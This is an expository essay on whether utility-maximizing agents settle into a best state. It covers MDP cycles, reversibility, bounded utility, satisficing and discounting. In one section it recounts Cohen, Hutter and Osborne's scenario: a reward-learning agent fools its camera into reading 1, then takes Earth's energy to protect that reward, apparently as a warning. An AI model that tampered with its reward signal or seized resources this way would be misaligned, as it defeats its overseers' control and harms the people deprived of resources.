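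In a world without chance, such a policy always leads to a cycle. If there are *N* states, an agent must repeat one within *N* steps. It then makes the same choice as before, reaches the same next state, and keeps going around the same loop. Rewards earned before the loop matter less and less over time, so the long-run average is the average reward around the loop. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) uses this fact in its analysis. Finding the best policy therefore means finding the reachable cycle with the highest average reward, a problem that *Polynomial Value Iteration Algorithms for Detrerminstic MDPs* (2013) studies.

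An agent can get the best average from a cycle that doesn't repeat a state within a round. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves this by cutting up any cycle that does. Suppose the singer repeats the round *M*, *N*, *M*, *N*, *Q*, which averages 6.8. It visits *M* twice, so we can cut it into *M*, *N*, which averages 7, and *M*, *N*, *Q*, which averages about 6.67. The average of the whole lies between the averages of the parts, so at least one part is at least as good as the whole. We can keep that part and cut again until no state repeats.

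The best cycle may contain just one state, in which case the agent stays there. No cycle can average more than the highest reward available in any single state, so if the agent can reach the state with that reward and keep it, perhaps by guarding it, staying there forever is optimal. The example of the agent that wants a lamp to be bright meets this condition, and the gala example would too if the singer's voice never tired. This is the part of steps 4 and 5 that holds in finite models, and it requires a state that the agent can keep.

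The guarantee is limited because the long-run average is unaffected by what happens in any finite period. The singer could waste her first thousand nights and still count as optimal, although stricter standards such as Blackwell optimality rule this out. Also, when chance plays a part, an agent may move irregularly among a group of states instead of following a fixed loop. For example, someone who repairs an old car whenever it rattles will find it sound in some months and rattling in others, in no regular order.

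The guarantee also doesn't give the agent a way to find the best policy. A popular method from 1960, Howard's policy iteration, works out the long-run results of the current policy and then switches every state at once to the action that looks best. Zhong and Ye built worlds without chance, with at most four actions per state, in which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states. Until those rounds are finished, no state has its best long-run average. If the agent instead changes only the one choice that brings the largest improvement in each round, the number of rounds grows only as a power of the numbers of states and actions, apart from logarithmic factors.

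But even the cautious method must evaluate every state in the model. The reachable universe may have far more distinguishable states than any agent inside it could list. A capable agent has to work with a simplified model or look for improvements near its current state.

### Agents that stop because moving costs too much

The theorem that comes closest to supporting the six steps is about an agent that searches nearby. It comes from *Worthwhile-to-move behaviors as temporary satisficing without too many sacrificing processes*, by the mathematician Hedy Attouch and the economist Antoine Soubeyran. Let *g*(*x*) be the agent's utility in state *x*, and let *d*(*x*, *y*) be the distance between states *x* and *y*, which measures how different they are. The agent moves from *x* to *y* only if

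*g*(*y*) − *g*(*x*) ≥ *θ* *d*(*x*, *y*),

where *θ* is a positive number that sets the least gain the agent will accept per unit of distance.

The upper bound on utility then limits how far the agent can ever travel. Suppose utility never exceeds 100, and the agent starts at 40 and moves only if it gains at least 2 points per kilometre. It can gain at most 60 points, so it can travel at most 30 kilometres. If it makes infinitely many moves within that distance, they must get shorter and shorter, and its path closes in on a single point. The theorem assumes that the space of states has no gaps, so this point is itself a state.

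To show that the agent also stops there, Attouch and Soubeyran assume that each move captures at least a fixed share of the largest available gain. Since the total gain is finite, the gains from successive moves shrink towards zero, and so does the largest available gain. Worthwhile moves therefore lie within a shrinking distance of the agent's current state. If utility never drops suddenly at a limit, no worthwhile move remains at the final point.

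If the utility a move uses up grows with the square of its distance, very short moves use almost none. An agent could then take steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The squares of these distances add up to about 1.64, but the distances add up to infinity, so a limited utility budget no longer limits how far the agent travels. For this case, Attouch and Soubeyran prove convergence only under extra conditions on the utility function, such as smoothness and a shape that rules out separate peaks.

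The agent's final state can also be poor. For example, a walker might start at the bottom of a steady slope 10 kilometres long. Her utility rises by 1 for each kilometre she climbs, but she demands a gain of 2 per kilometre to justify the effort. No move is worthwhile, so she stays at the bottom with a utility of 0, although the top would give her 10. The top is the slope's only *local maximum*, a state at least as good as all those near it. Attouch and Soubeyran note that a resting point can lie below every local maximum, as this one does. A walker who ignored the effort and always climbed would reach the top.

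So the theorem does support a tendency towards stasis, but for a different reason from the one in step 5. The agent stops because further improvement would take more than it is worth, even though the agent may be far from its highest-ranked state.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can stay in any state it reaches, but the singer has to leave the gala because of her voice. It requires every voluntary move to raise the agent's current utility, which rules out her move from the wedding to the café. Her best plan includes that move, because it accepts a worse night for the sake of the next one.

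States in this model can be routines, such as always buying the same brand or doing a job in the same way, so an agent that stops moving keeps repeating its last routine rather than doing nothing. For example, a shopkeeper who has settled on her opening hours still has to open the shop every morning. Attouch and Soubeyran subtract the cost of maintaining a routine from the utility it provides.

### A finite reversible world has no attractors

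An agent is part of the world it acts on, although so far we have treated it as separate. The world as a whole may be unable to stay in any one state.

In a finite world that is closed, meaning nothing enters or leaves, and where nothing happens by chance, each state has exactly one possible successor. If the world is also reversible, each state has exactly one possible predecessor too, so the present fixes the past. The passage of time then only permutes the states, and two different states never lead to the same one.

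Every state in such a world lies on a loop, so the world eventually returns to any state it has been in. Starting from any state, the world must eventually repeat one because it has only finitely many. The first state to repeat must be the starting one, since any other would have two predecessors, one for each appearance.

This rules out attractors. If the world can never leave a certain set of states, it can never enter that set from outside. Each state in the set has a different successor, which is also in the set, so the successors fill the set. Every state in the set therefore has its one predecessor inside the set. In particular, an absorbing state is its own predecessor, so the world can be in that state only if it has always been there.

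Toffoli's *Entropy? Honest!* (2017) illustrates the contrast with worlds of ten states, numbered 0 to 9. In one, each step halves the number and rounds down. Starting from 9, the world goes to 4, 2, 1 and then 0, where it stays. Every other number also reaches 0, so 0 is both absorbing and an attractor. But this world isn't reversible, because 2 and 3 both lead to 1.

Now suppose the rule is to add 3 and keep only the last digit. Starting from 0, the world goes through 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4 and 7 before returning to 0. The rule can be reversed by subtracting 3, and the world never settles on one number. An agent that ranked 0 highest would see it once every ten steps.

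Some papers use "attractor" more loosely. *Covariant influences for finite discrete dynamical systems* (2021) uses it for any cycle that a finite deterministic system ends up in. A reversible world has such cycles, but no state outside a cycle leads into it, so these cycles are not attractors in the sense used here.

Toffoli points out that physicists believe the fundamental laws are reversible, in both their classical and quantum forms. A quantum system of finite dimension has infinitely many states, so it may come only close to an earlier state rather than return to it exactly. But if the system is closed, any two different states stay as distinguishable as they were, so they can never evolve into the same state.

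Finiteness therefore supports one step of the argument and undermines another. If there are finitely many states, one of them must rank highest. But if the world is also closed and reversible, it can't stay in that state forever unless it was always there.

The return could take an extraordinarily long time. A loop can contain as many steps as the world has states, and the number of states in the reachable universe could have about 10¹²¹ digits. The proof allows the world to look settled for trillions of years. Milk stirred into coffee stays mixed for longer than anyone could wait, although its molecules never stop moving. An enormous number of exact states count as "mixed", and the coffee can pass from one to another without any visible change.

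Absorbing states in a Markov decision process work the same way. In the model of the old car, for example, "scrapped" covers many exact states. Cars that reach the scrapyard after different accidents leave different heaps of metal, so their histories merge only in the model. A car can therefore be scrapped for good, as far as any owner is concerned, even under reversible laws.

The proof also applies only to a closed world. Cosmic expansion keeps carrying matter out of the part of the universe that people can reach, so that part is not closed and may settle even if the whole universe does not.

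### How part of the world can settle

In the room with the lamp, the agent turns the switch until the lamp is bright, whether it was off, dim or already bright, so three possible states of the lamp become one. Reversible laws would forbid this if the lamp were the whole world.

The agent can make this change if it has a notepad with a blank page and writes down the lamp's old setting. The lamp always ends up bright, and the page reads "off", "dim" or "bright", depending on how the lamp started. The three starting states still lead to three different final states, but the final states differ in what is written on the page instead of in the lamp's setting.

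*Entropy* measures how many exact states fit a description. In Toffoli's simplest version, it is the number of those states, though physicists usually use the logarithm of that number. The lamp's entropy falls when its three possible settings become one, and the notepad's entropy rises because its page was certain to be blank before and could now hold any of three notes.

In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) argues that all goal-directed behaviour has this form. A footballer tries to get the ball into the goal from wherever it starts, so many starting positions lead to a small range of final ones. The information about where the ball started must go elsewhere, such as into the players' memories or the heat they give off. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd likewise describe control as moving a system from high-entropy states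 to low-entropy ones. They add that we can always treat an open system as part of a larger closed one whose evolution loses no information.

Samengo's main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass only from right to left, so eventually all the gas is on the left. If we look at the gas alone, it moves from many possible arrangements to a much smaller set, and its shrinking looks goal-directed. But the demon's memory now records where the molecules came from. If we count the demon as part of the system, the entropy hasn't changed.

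Whether a system appears to move towards a goal therefore depends partly on where we draw its boundary. Samengo concludes that observers create agents by choosing boundaries. The example supports a weaker conclusion, since the gas ends up on the left whoever is watching. The boundary determines whether we count the demon's full memory as part of the result.

A part of the world can therefore have an attractor even though the whole has none. But staying at the attractor may take continuing work. If a child keeps changing the lamp, the agent needs a blank page for every correction, so a notepad with a hundred pages allows only a hundred corrections. The agent can erase old pages, but this moves the information elsewhere, usually as heat. Living things face the same problem. Samengo describes how animal cells take in order as glucose and oxygen and release disorder as carbon dioxide, water and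 heat.

The surroundings must also be able to take up the disorder. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), copying a fact about the world into a memory that already contains something else requires first clearing the memory by moving its old contents into a third system with low entropy. If every possible state of the universe is equally likely, entropy is at its maximum and no such system is available. The agent then could not clear its notepad, so it could not reliably return the lamp to bright after the child had changed it.

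## What changes if utility is bounded or unbounded?

If an agent knows its universe is small, an upper limit on its utility affects which risks it takes but need not affect which state it ranks highest. The limit matters more if the agent doesn't know how big the universe is, because without one it may be unable to compare its plans. A limit doesn't by itself make the agent stop in either case.

### Two ways to value planets

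Suppose two agents both want as many inhabited planets as possible. For *n* planets, the first has utility *U*(*n*) = 1 − 1/*n*² and the second has utility *V*(*n*) = *n*. *U* is 0 for 1 planet, 0.75 for 2, 0.99 for 10 and 0.9999 for 100. Each extra planet raises *U* without bringing it to 1, so *U*, like the basketball player's success rate, is bounded but has no maximum. The blog post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* mistakenly treats "bounded" as meaning that a utility function has both a maximum and a minimum, but *U* has only a minimum, at one planet.

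Now suppose there is room for only a million planets. Then *V* cannot exceed 1,000,000, so the "unbounded" formula is bounded over the possible states. *U* now has a maximum too, and both agents rank a million planets highest. Any formula has a maximum on a finite list of states, however fast it grows.

The two agents still disagree about gambles. Suppose each can take 10 planets for certain or toss a coin for either 1 planet or a million. The first agent takes the 10 planets, because their utility is 0.99 and the expected utility of the toss is about 0.5. The second agent compares 10 with about 500,000 and tosses the coin.

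### When the agent doesn't know how big the universe is

Suppose the agents think there is a 1/2 chance that the universe has room for 2 planets, a 1/4 chance that it has room for 4, a 1/8 chance that it has room for 8, and so on. Each of these universes is finite and has a highest-ranked state, so steps 1 to 3 hold whichever one is real. But if the second agent plans to fill the universe, its expected utility is 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + …, which is 1 + 1 + 1 + … and therefore infinite. A worse plan that works only half the time also has infinite expected utility, so the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between them.

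The first agent does not have this problem. Its expected utility is 6/7 if its plan is certain to fill the universe, and 3/7 if the plan has a 50% chance of working and otherwise leaves one planet.

Unbounded utility doesn't always lead to infinite expectations. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* imagines that the chance of exactly *n* planets is 1/2ⁿ and that each planet adds 1 unit of utility. The expected utility is 2, because large universes become improbable faster than they become valuable. Another commenter replies that this requires very strange starting beliefs that give big numbers very low probability.

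Some well-known ways of assigning probabilities don't make high-utility outcomes unlikely enough to keep expected utility finite. The Solomonoff prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in the program that describes it. Writing a number *m* takes about log₂ *m* bits, so a universe with *m* happy people gets a probability of roughly a constant divided by *m*. If each happy person is worth 1, a universe with a billion of them adds about as much to expected utility as a universe with a million, so the total diverges. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* sketches this calculation and suggests how to extend it to other utility functions.

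A more general theorem comes from the mathematician Peter de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*. In his model, the agent acts, its environment returns a perception, and this repeats forever. Utility depends on the whole sequence of perceptions. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program can simulate, and a program can calculate a lower limit for each of these probabilities.
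- Utility has no upper limit, and for any number, a program can find an opening run of perceptions that guarantees at least that much utility.

Under these assumptions, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. It is undefined if utility is also unbounded below in the same way.

The proof relies on short programs that print enormous numbers. Let *B*(*n*) be the largest number printed by any of the first *n* programs on a list. *B*(*n*) infinitely often exceeds any function that a program can calculate. For each program on the list, de Blanc constructs an environment that reproduces everything the agent has perceived so far and then supplies perceptions worth at least the number the program prints. A program can calculate a lower bound on the probabilities of these environments, so the probabilities cannot shrink fast enough to offset *B*. Infinitely many of the environments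 each add at least 1 to expected utility, so the total cannot be finite.

These environments match the agent's experience exactly, so the agent can't use that experience to rule them out. Its actions don't affect them, so they add the same infinite amount to the expected utility of every policy. An agent that relied on expected utility would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

De Blanc questions basing utility on perceptions, which he compares to caring about your perception of your family rather than about your family. A more important limit for the six steps is that the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that is certain of a maximum size for the universe, because such an agent gives no probability to larger environments. Being certain that the universe is finite isn't enough, as the planets show, and neither is thinking that Sandberg and Manheim's limit on information is very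 probably correct. If the agent spreads even a one-in-a-billion doubt across all the programs, the total is infinite again.

### Lotteries that are better than themselves

The planets are a version of the St Petersburg paradox, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, which makes the expected gain in utility finite. Karl Menger objected in 1934 that bigger prizes bring the paradox back for any unbounded utility function. If utility has no upper limit, there are prizes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a lottery can offer them with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

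*The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) disputes Menger's conclusion. With logarithmic utility, losing everything is infinitely bad, so a player would not pay her entire wealth to play Menger's game, though she would pay any smaller amount. The paper defends even this, because the smallest prize in the game is already a substantial gain. That makes this particular game less absurd, but its expected utility is still infinite.

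An agent can satisfy the assumptions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and have unbounded utility, because the theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Problems arise if the agent must also rank lotteries with infinitely many outcomes by their expected utility.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano found a contradiction that doesn't depend on expected utility, or on numbers at all. Suppose there is an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that an agent would rather toss a coin for the next prize or nothing than have the current prize for certain. Now compare two lotteries:

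| Chance | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Nothing | Coin toss: nothing or prize 1 |
| 1/4 | Prize 1 | Coin toss: nothing or prize 2 |
| 1/8 | Prize 2 | Coin toss: nothing or prize 3 |
| and so on | | |

The agent prefers the second lottery in every row, so it should prefer the second lottery overall. But the two lotteries are the same, so the agent prefers a lottery to itself. The second lottery gives prize 1 a chance of 1/4 (half of 1/2), prize 2 a chance of 1/8 (half of 1/4), and so on, just as the first does.

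To avoid this problem, we must deny that such a series of prizes exists, refuse to rank lotteries like these, or reject *dominance*, the rule that improving every part of a lottery improves the whole. Rejecting dominance is harder to accept if utility is unbounded in both directions, because Christiano showed that a weaker rule then fails too. This rule says that if every lottery in a mixture is at least as good as a given outcome, so is the mixture.

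For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. They gain 2 if this takes one toss, lose 8 if it takes two, gain 24 if it takes three, lose 64 if it takes four, gain 160 if it takes five, and so on. Multiplying each outcome by its chance gives 1, −2, 3, −4, 5 and so on. If we pair the first outcome with the second and the third with the fourth, each pair is a bet worth less than −1, given that one of its outcomes occurs. If we instead leave the first alone and pair the second with the third, and so on, each part is worth more than 1. The weaker rule then implies that the whole lottery is both worse than losing 1 and better than gaining 1.

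*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes how the philosopher Vann McGee turned the problem into a series of bets. In a simplified version, someone again tosses a coin until it lands heads. The first bet loses 1 if heads lands on the first toss and wins 3 if it lands on the second. The second bet loses 4 if heads lands on the second toss and wins 12 if it lands on the third. The third loses 13 if heads lands on the third toss and wins 39 if it lands on the fourth. Each bet looks good, because a loss is twice as likely as a win but the win is three times as large. Yet an agent that accepts the whole series loses exactly 1, no matter when heads lands. The stakes must grow without limit, so an agent with bounded utility never faces the full series.

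McGee admitted that nobody can make infinitely many bets, but thought it would be surprising if rationality depended on that limit. His argument is a weaker reason for bounded utility than Christiano's contradiction, which involves only one choice.

### Keeping utility unbounded

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) keeps utility unbounded and uses an extended number system to give St Petersburg lotteries infinite values of different sizes. A half chance of such a lottery is then worth half as much as the lottery, so plans that always work can be compared with plans that work half the time.

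This approach gives up von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumption of *continuity*. If someone prefers a holiday to a sandwich and a sandwich to nothing, then under continuity a small enough chance of the holiday is worse than the sandwich. But if a lottery has infinite value, any chance of playing it, however small, is better than the sandwich. The new numbers also cannot remove Christiano's contradiction, since it doesn't use numbers. The approach must still either give up dominance for some infinite mixtures or leave some lotteries unranked.

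An agent could also consider only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. This removes the contradictions, but it is hard to apply if the agent can always think of a larger universe that might be real. Bounded utility seems the simplest consistent choice for an agent that wants to rank every lottery, but an agent that accepts a narrower theory of choice doesn't have to adopt it.

### Caution near the ceiling

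The main objection to bounded utility is that an agent near its upper limit turns down enormous gains to avoid tiny risks. Suppose the first agent has 100 planets and could expand to 100 million, with some risk of ending up with only one. Its utility is already 0.9999, and success would raise it to almost exactly 1, so it refuses if the risk of failure is above about 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 planets, it would refuse a risk above about 1 in a million, even if success would let it fill a galaxy.

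The second agent is just as extreme in the other direction. With 100 planets, it would accept the same offer if the chance of success were only slightly above 1 in a million. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* describes a related argument by the economist Robert Aumann. If utility is unbounded, then however small the chance of success, some prize is so good that the agent would trade a long and happy life for a gamble that brings the prize if it succeeds and death if it fails. Aumann's argument doesn't rule out infinite utility, since a long and happy life could itself have infinite utility and rank highest.

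Choosing the limit is also hard. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argues that a low limit makes an agent insensitive to how many people it could help, while an astronomically high one makes no practical difference. The commenter also predicts that an agent near its limit would care less and less about each new thing, until it suffered a kind of "utility death". But having little left to gain doesn't make an agent's present situation dull. An agent with a utility of 0.9999 out of a maximum of 1 has little left to gain because its situation is already almost as good as possible.

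Such an agent also has a reason to keep acting. Going from 100 planets to 101 raises *U* by about two millionths, so the agent would add the extra planet if doing so took no resources and carried no risk.

### Why an agent might keep counting ten paperclips

Planets are an open-ended goal. It seems easier to make an agent stop by giving it a goal it can finish, such as making ten paperclips. Its utility is 1 if there are ten paperclips and 0 otherwise, so there is a maximum that the agent can easily reach.

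The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that even this agent might never stop. He called the problem *infrastructure profusion*, in which an AI turns more and more of the world into equipment for pursuing a modest goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, uses the ten paperclips as an example. Once the agent seems to have made them, it always gains more from becoming surer that there are ten than from doing nothing.

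In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher quotes Bostrom's argument that a sensible agent would never assign exactly zero probability to having failed, because its perceptions are uncertain. It might have miscounted, or one paperclip could be defective. Evidence multiplies the odds of success by some factor, but multiplying finite odds by a finite factor never produces certainty.

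Step 5 of the argument leaves out the agent's uncertainty. The world may already be in a state with a utility of 1, but the agent chooses by *expected* utility, which is below 1 as long as the agent has any doubt that the world is in such a state.

### What another check is worth

Suppose success has a utility of 1 and the agent is 99 per cent confident that it has succeeded. Each check fixes nine tenths of the remaining possible mistakes, so it cuts the agent's doubt to a tenth. The last column shows the agent's net gain if each check also uses up 0.001 of utility.

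| Check | Doubt before | Doubt after | Gain if free | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Second | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | −0.0001 |
| Third | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | −0.00091 |

If checks carry no penalty, each one brings a gain and the agent never stops, even though the total gain can never exceed 0.01. If each check carries a penalty of 0.001, the agent checks once and then stops, because a second check would gain it less than 0.001.

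An agent with bounded utility therefore stops only if effort reduces its utility or it becomes certain that it has reached the maximum. Even a tiny reduction is enough. If each check subtracts a trillionth from its utility, the agent stops after ten checks, only nine more than when each check subtracted a billion times as much.

But a drawback of checking can stop the agent only if it matters to the agent itself, as missing dinner matters to a person who counts paperclips all afternoon. An agent that values only the paperclips loses nothing by using up electricity that other people need, so its only reason to stop is a risk to the paperclips. If every check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining a paperclip beyond repair, the agent stops after three, because a fourth would reduce its doubt by only 0.000009, which is less than the 0.00001 risk of ruining a paperclip.

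### Guarding a reward forever

For some goals, an agent has to protect the result as well as check it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne studied an agent that learns its goal from the rewards it receives in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). To explain the idea in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter imagine a box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. An agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as a reward.

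The agent cannot tell at first whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can test this by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent then tries to make the camera see a 1 forever.

The reward cannot go above 1, but the agent can still make losing it less likely. Cohen and Hutter argue that more energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person will damage the camera. They conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* adds that this would leave people none for growing food.

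The conclusion assumes, among other things, that the agent could gain that much power, that it plans far ahead, and that extra protection is worth more to it than the risks of obtaining it, such as people fighting back. If these assumptions hold, the agent becomes busier than ever after reaching its highest possible reward, which is the opposite of what step 5 predicts.

### When doubt runs out

A real machine's doubt can reach zero because of rounding. Computers commonly store numbers to about 16 significant digits. If a machine stored its confidence this way, started at 0.99 and cut its doubt tenfold with each check, its confidence would round to exactly 1 after 15 checks. A sixteenth check would then have no expected benefit. If the machine stored its doubt instead, it could continue for about 300 more checks, because computers can store very small numbers more precisely than numbers very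 close to 1.

An agent can also remain unsure but have no reason to keep checking. If its goal is to deliver milk by noon, it might check the delivery repeatedly at 11.55. After noon it can no longer correct a mistake, so further checks are worth nothing to it, even if it is still unsure that the milk arrived.

Designers could instead tell the agent to stop at 95 per cent confidence. This is a form of *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for aiming at a good enough result rather than the best one. Doubt about whether it is really 95 per cent confident need not restart the problem, because the agent can stop when its confidence reaches that level without being certain that it has. Similarly, a thermostat switches off the heating when its reading reaches 20 degrees, without first checking that it has read 20 degrees.

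According to Danaher, Bostrom replies that the AI might reach 95 per cent in a way people didn't expect. Danaher says he doesn't know what to make of this. Bostrom's reply is a reason to worry about what the agent does before it stops, but not to think it won't stop.

The threshold must also be achievable. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) finds that an agent's exploration does not settle if its satisfaction level is too high. The paperclip agent could have the same problem if it made all its checks with one camera, and there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the camera always hid a certain defect. More checks with that camera could never raise the agent's confidence above 99.9 per cent. If its designers required 99.99 per cent, it would keep looking for other evidence. An agent that simply maximized expected utility would have no reason to continue if it had no other way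 to check.

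## What does discounting the future do?

Discounting can give an agent a best plan when it would otherwise postpone its reward forever. It also makes agents use up resources sooner, and steep discounting can make them settle for a poor state because a better one is too far away.

### Bliss without discounting

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He imagined a community that lasts forever and never changes in size or tastes. He refused to discount its later enjoyment, calling such discounting "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on a weak imagination. He may have felt differently about his own life. In an earlier after-dinner talk, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023), he seemed to favour the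 present. The economist Ken-Ichi Akao suggests that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the paper was about what is best for society.

Without discounting, enjoyment over endless time usually adds up to infinity, so we can't rank plans by their totals. HET Website's *The Ramsey Exercise* explains that Ramsey instead measured how far each plan falls short of the highest attainable rate of enjoyment, which he called *Bliss*. Suppose Bliss is 8 a year. A plan that yields 3, then 5, then 8 every year after falls short by 5 + 3 = 8 in total. A plan that yields 4 for three years and then 8 every year after falls short by 12, so it is worse. A plan that yields 7 forever has an infinite shortfall and is worse than both.

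Ramsey concluded that the community must save enough to reach Bliss or to get ever closer to it. It can always do so, even with tiny savings. If it sets aside £1 in the first year, half a pound in the second, a third of a pound in the third and so on, its capital eventually passes any limit, even though the amount it saves each year shrinks towards zero.

Ramsey also worked out how fast to save. The amount saved per year, multiplied by the utility of an extra pound of spending, should equal the gap between Bliss and current utility. He credited John Maynard Keynes with a short argument for this rule. In his example, Bliss is 8, and a family with £500 a year saves £300 and spends £200, which gives it a utility of 3. If it spends one more pound, its approach to Bliss takes 1/300 of a year longer, and it loses (8 − 3)/300, or 1/60, in utility. The extra pound of spending also adds about 1/60,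 so the family can't gain by saving more or less. Ramsey admitted that the rule requires far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

This is an early model of an agent that heads for the best state it can reach and stays there, which matches the prediction in steps 2 to 4. But the community ends in lasting enjoyment, not death or exhaustion. People at Bliss keep consuming and may keep working, since Ramsey defined enjoyment as what remains after subtracting the burden of work. If more capital always helps a little, Bliss is only a supremum, so the community never stops saving. Ramsey considered the model's most serious omission to be wars and earthquakes that destroy savings.

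Ramsey also considered a person who lives for a fixed number of years. If the life is long enough, the person saves at first and then spends the savings down to the amount left to heirs. An agent with a known end date may therefore use up its resources even if it doesn't discount the future, because it will have no use for them afterwards.

### Waiting forever

An agent that doesn't discount and has no end date may have no best plan, even if its utility is bounded. Marcus Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) gives an example in which an agent can claim a single reward at any step. The reward at step *k* is 1 − 1/*k*, so it is 0 at step 1 and 9/10 at step 10. An agent that will live for *m* steps should claim the reward at the last one, so the longer it will live, the longer it should wait. An immortal agent that follows the limit of these plans never claims the reward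 and gets 0, although it could have had a reward as close to 1 as it liked.

Hutter points out that even an agent that always plans only two steps ahead would wait forever, because at every step, claiming the reward at the next step looks better than claiming it now.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which develops a mathematical model of an ideal AI agent, describes a similar problem under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works √*l* days in a row may take *l* days of holiday. A day of holiday is worth 1 and a day of work is worth 0. If the agent has 110 days to live, it should work for the first 10 and take the other 100 off. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give it only 72 days of holiday. The longer the agent expects to live, the longer it should work first, so an immortal agent never takes a holiday.

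This agent does have good plans. It could work for one day and take one off, then work for two and take four off, then work for three and take nine off, and so on. Its long-run average would be 1 per day, the highest possible. Its mistake is to assume that the limit of the best plans for finite lifetimes is the best plan for an endless one.

Economists have looked for conditions under which such a limit is best. *Constructing the Optimal Solutions to the Undiscounted Continuous-Time Infinite Horizon Optimization Problems* (2008) uses the *overtaking criterion*, which compares the running totals of two plans instead of their infinite sums. A plan is optimal if no other plan ends up permanently ahead of it. In Hutter's example no plan is optimal, because a plan to claim the reward at any step ends up permanently behind a plan to claim it one step later.

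### How discounting ends the wait

If Hutter's agent discounts by a factor *γ* per step, waiting from step *k* to step *k* + 1 multiplies the present value of its reward by

*γk*²/(*k*² − 1).

This is greater than 1 only while *k*² is less than 1/(1 − *γ*). With *γ* = 0.95, the agent claims the reward at step 5 and gets 0.8. With *γ* = 0.999, it waits until step 32 and gets about 0.97. The wait grows without limit as *γ* approaches 1, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* warns that this brings back the problem with immortal agents.

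Discounting also guarantees a best history in much more general cases. Suppose an agent has finitely many actions at each step, its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and nothing happens by chance. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first 200 steps can add at most 0.0007 to the value of a history. Two histories that agree for a long time therefore have nearly the same value, which makes value a continuous function of the history. The set of histories is compact in the relevant sense, so by the extreme value theorem, at least one history is best.

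Without discounting, the value can drop suddenly, as it did at the edge of the cliff. Histories in which Hutter's agent claims its reward later and later get closer and closer to the history in which it never does. Their values approach 1, but that history has a value of 0.

So with discounting, the version of step 3 about histories holds. An agent that discounts and has bounded rewards has a highest-ranked history even if time never ends. But that history need not end in the highest-ranked state, or in any fixed state.

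### Eating a cake

Economists study a similar problem in which an agent eats a cake that never grows over time. Davidsson (2008), in *Cake Eating in Finite and Infinite Time*, sets it up first with a finite number of periods and then with infinitely many.

Suppose the cake has ten slices, and eating *c* slices in one period gives a utility of ln(1 + *c*), where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra slice in the same period adds less utility than the one before, so an agent that doesn't discount spreads the cake evenly over the time it has.

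| Periods | Slices per period | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 6.93 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 9.95 |

The total rises towards 10 but no plan reaches it, because ln(1 + *c*) is less than *c* when *c* is above 0. The limit of these plans is to eat nothing in every period, which gives a total of 0.

*Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems* (2008) compares plans without such waste. It assumes that a "doomsday" arrives suddenly and that people eat everything they have left just before it. This is fairer to savers, whose stocks would otherwise not count in the comparison. But an agent that has eaten nothing until then still does poorly, because eating the whole cake on the last day gives a utility of only 2.40.

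With a discount factor of 0.95, the same agent has a best plan. It eats about 1.3 slices in the first period and a little less in each later one, and it finishes the cake in period 17. Discounting stops the agent from postponing endlessly, but leads it to exhaust the cake.

Whether the cake runs out depends on how much utility the last crumbs add. Suppose the utility of eating *c* is ln *c*, so that eating nothing in any period is infinitely bad. If the agent moves a crumb from one period to the next, it loses utility in proportion to 1/*c* in the first period and gains utility in proportion to *b*/*c*′ in the second, where *b* is the discount factor and *c*′ is the later portion. On the best plan the loss equals the gain, so *c*′ = *bc*. If the first portion is *c*, the portions are *c*, *bc*, *b*²*c* and so on, which add up to *c*/(1 − *b*). This sum must equal the whole cake, so the first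 portion is a share 1 − *b* of it. The same reasoning applies in every later period, so the agent eats a share 1 − *b* of what is left each time and never finishes the cake.

At *b* = 0.95, the agent eats 5 per cent of the remaining cake each period. Half of the cake remains after about 13.5 periods and 0.6 per cent after 100, but the amount never reaches zero. This assumes the cake is infinitely divisible. A kilogram of sugar eaten at the same rate would be down to its last molecule after about 1,090 periods.

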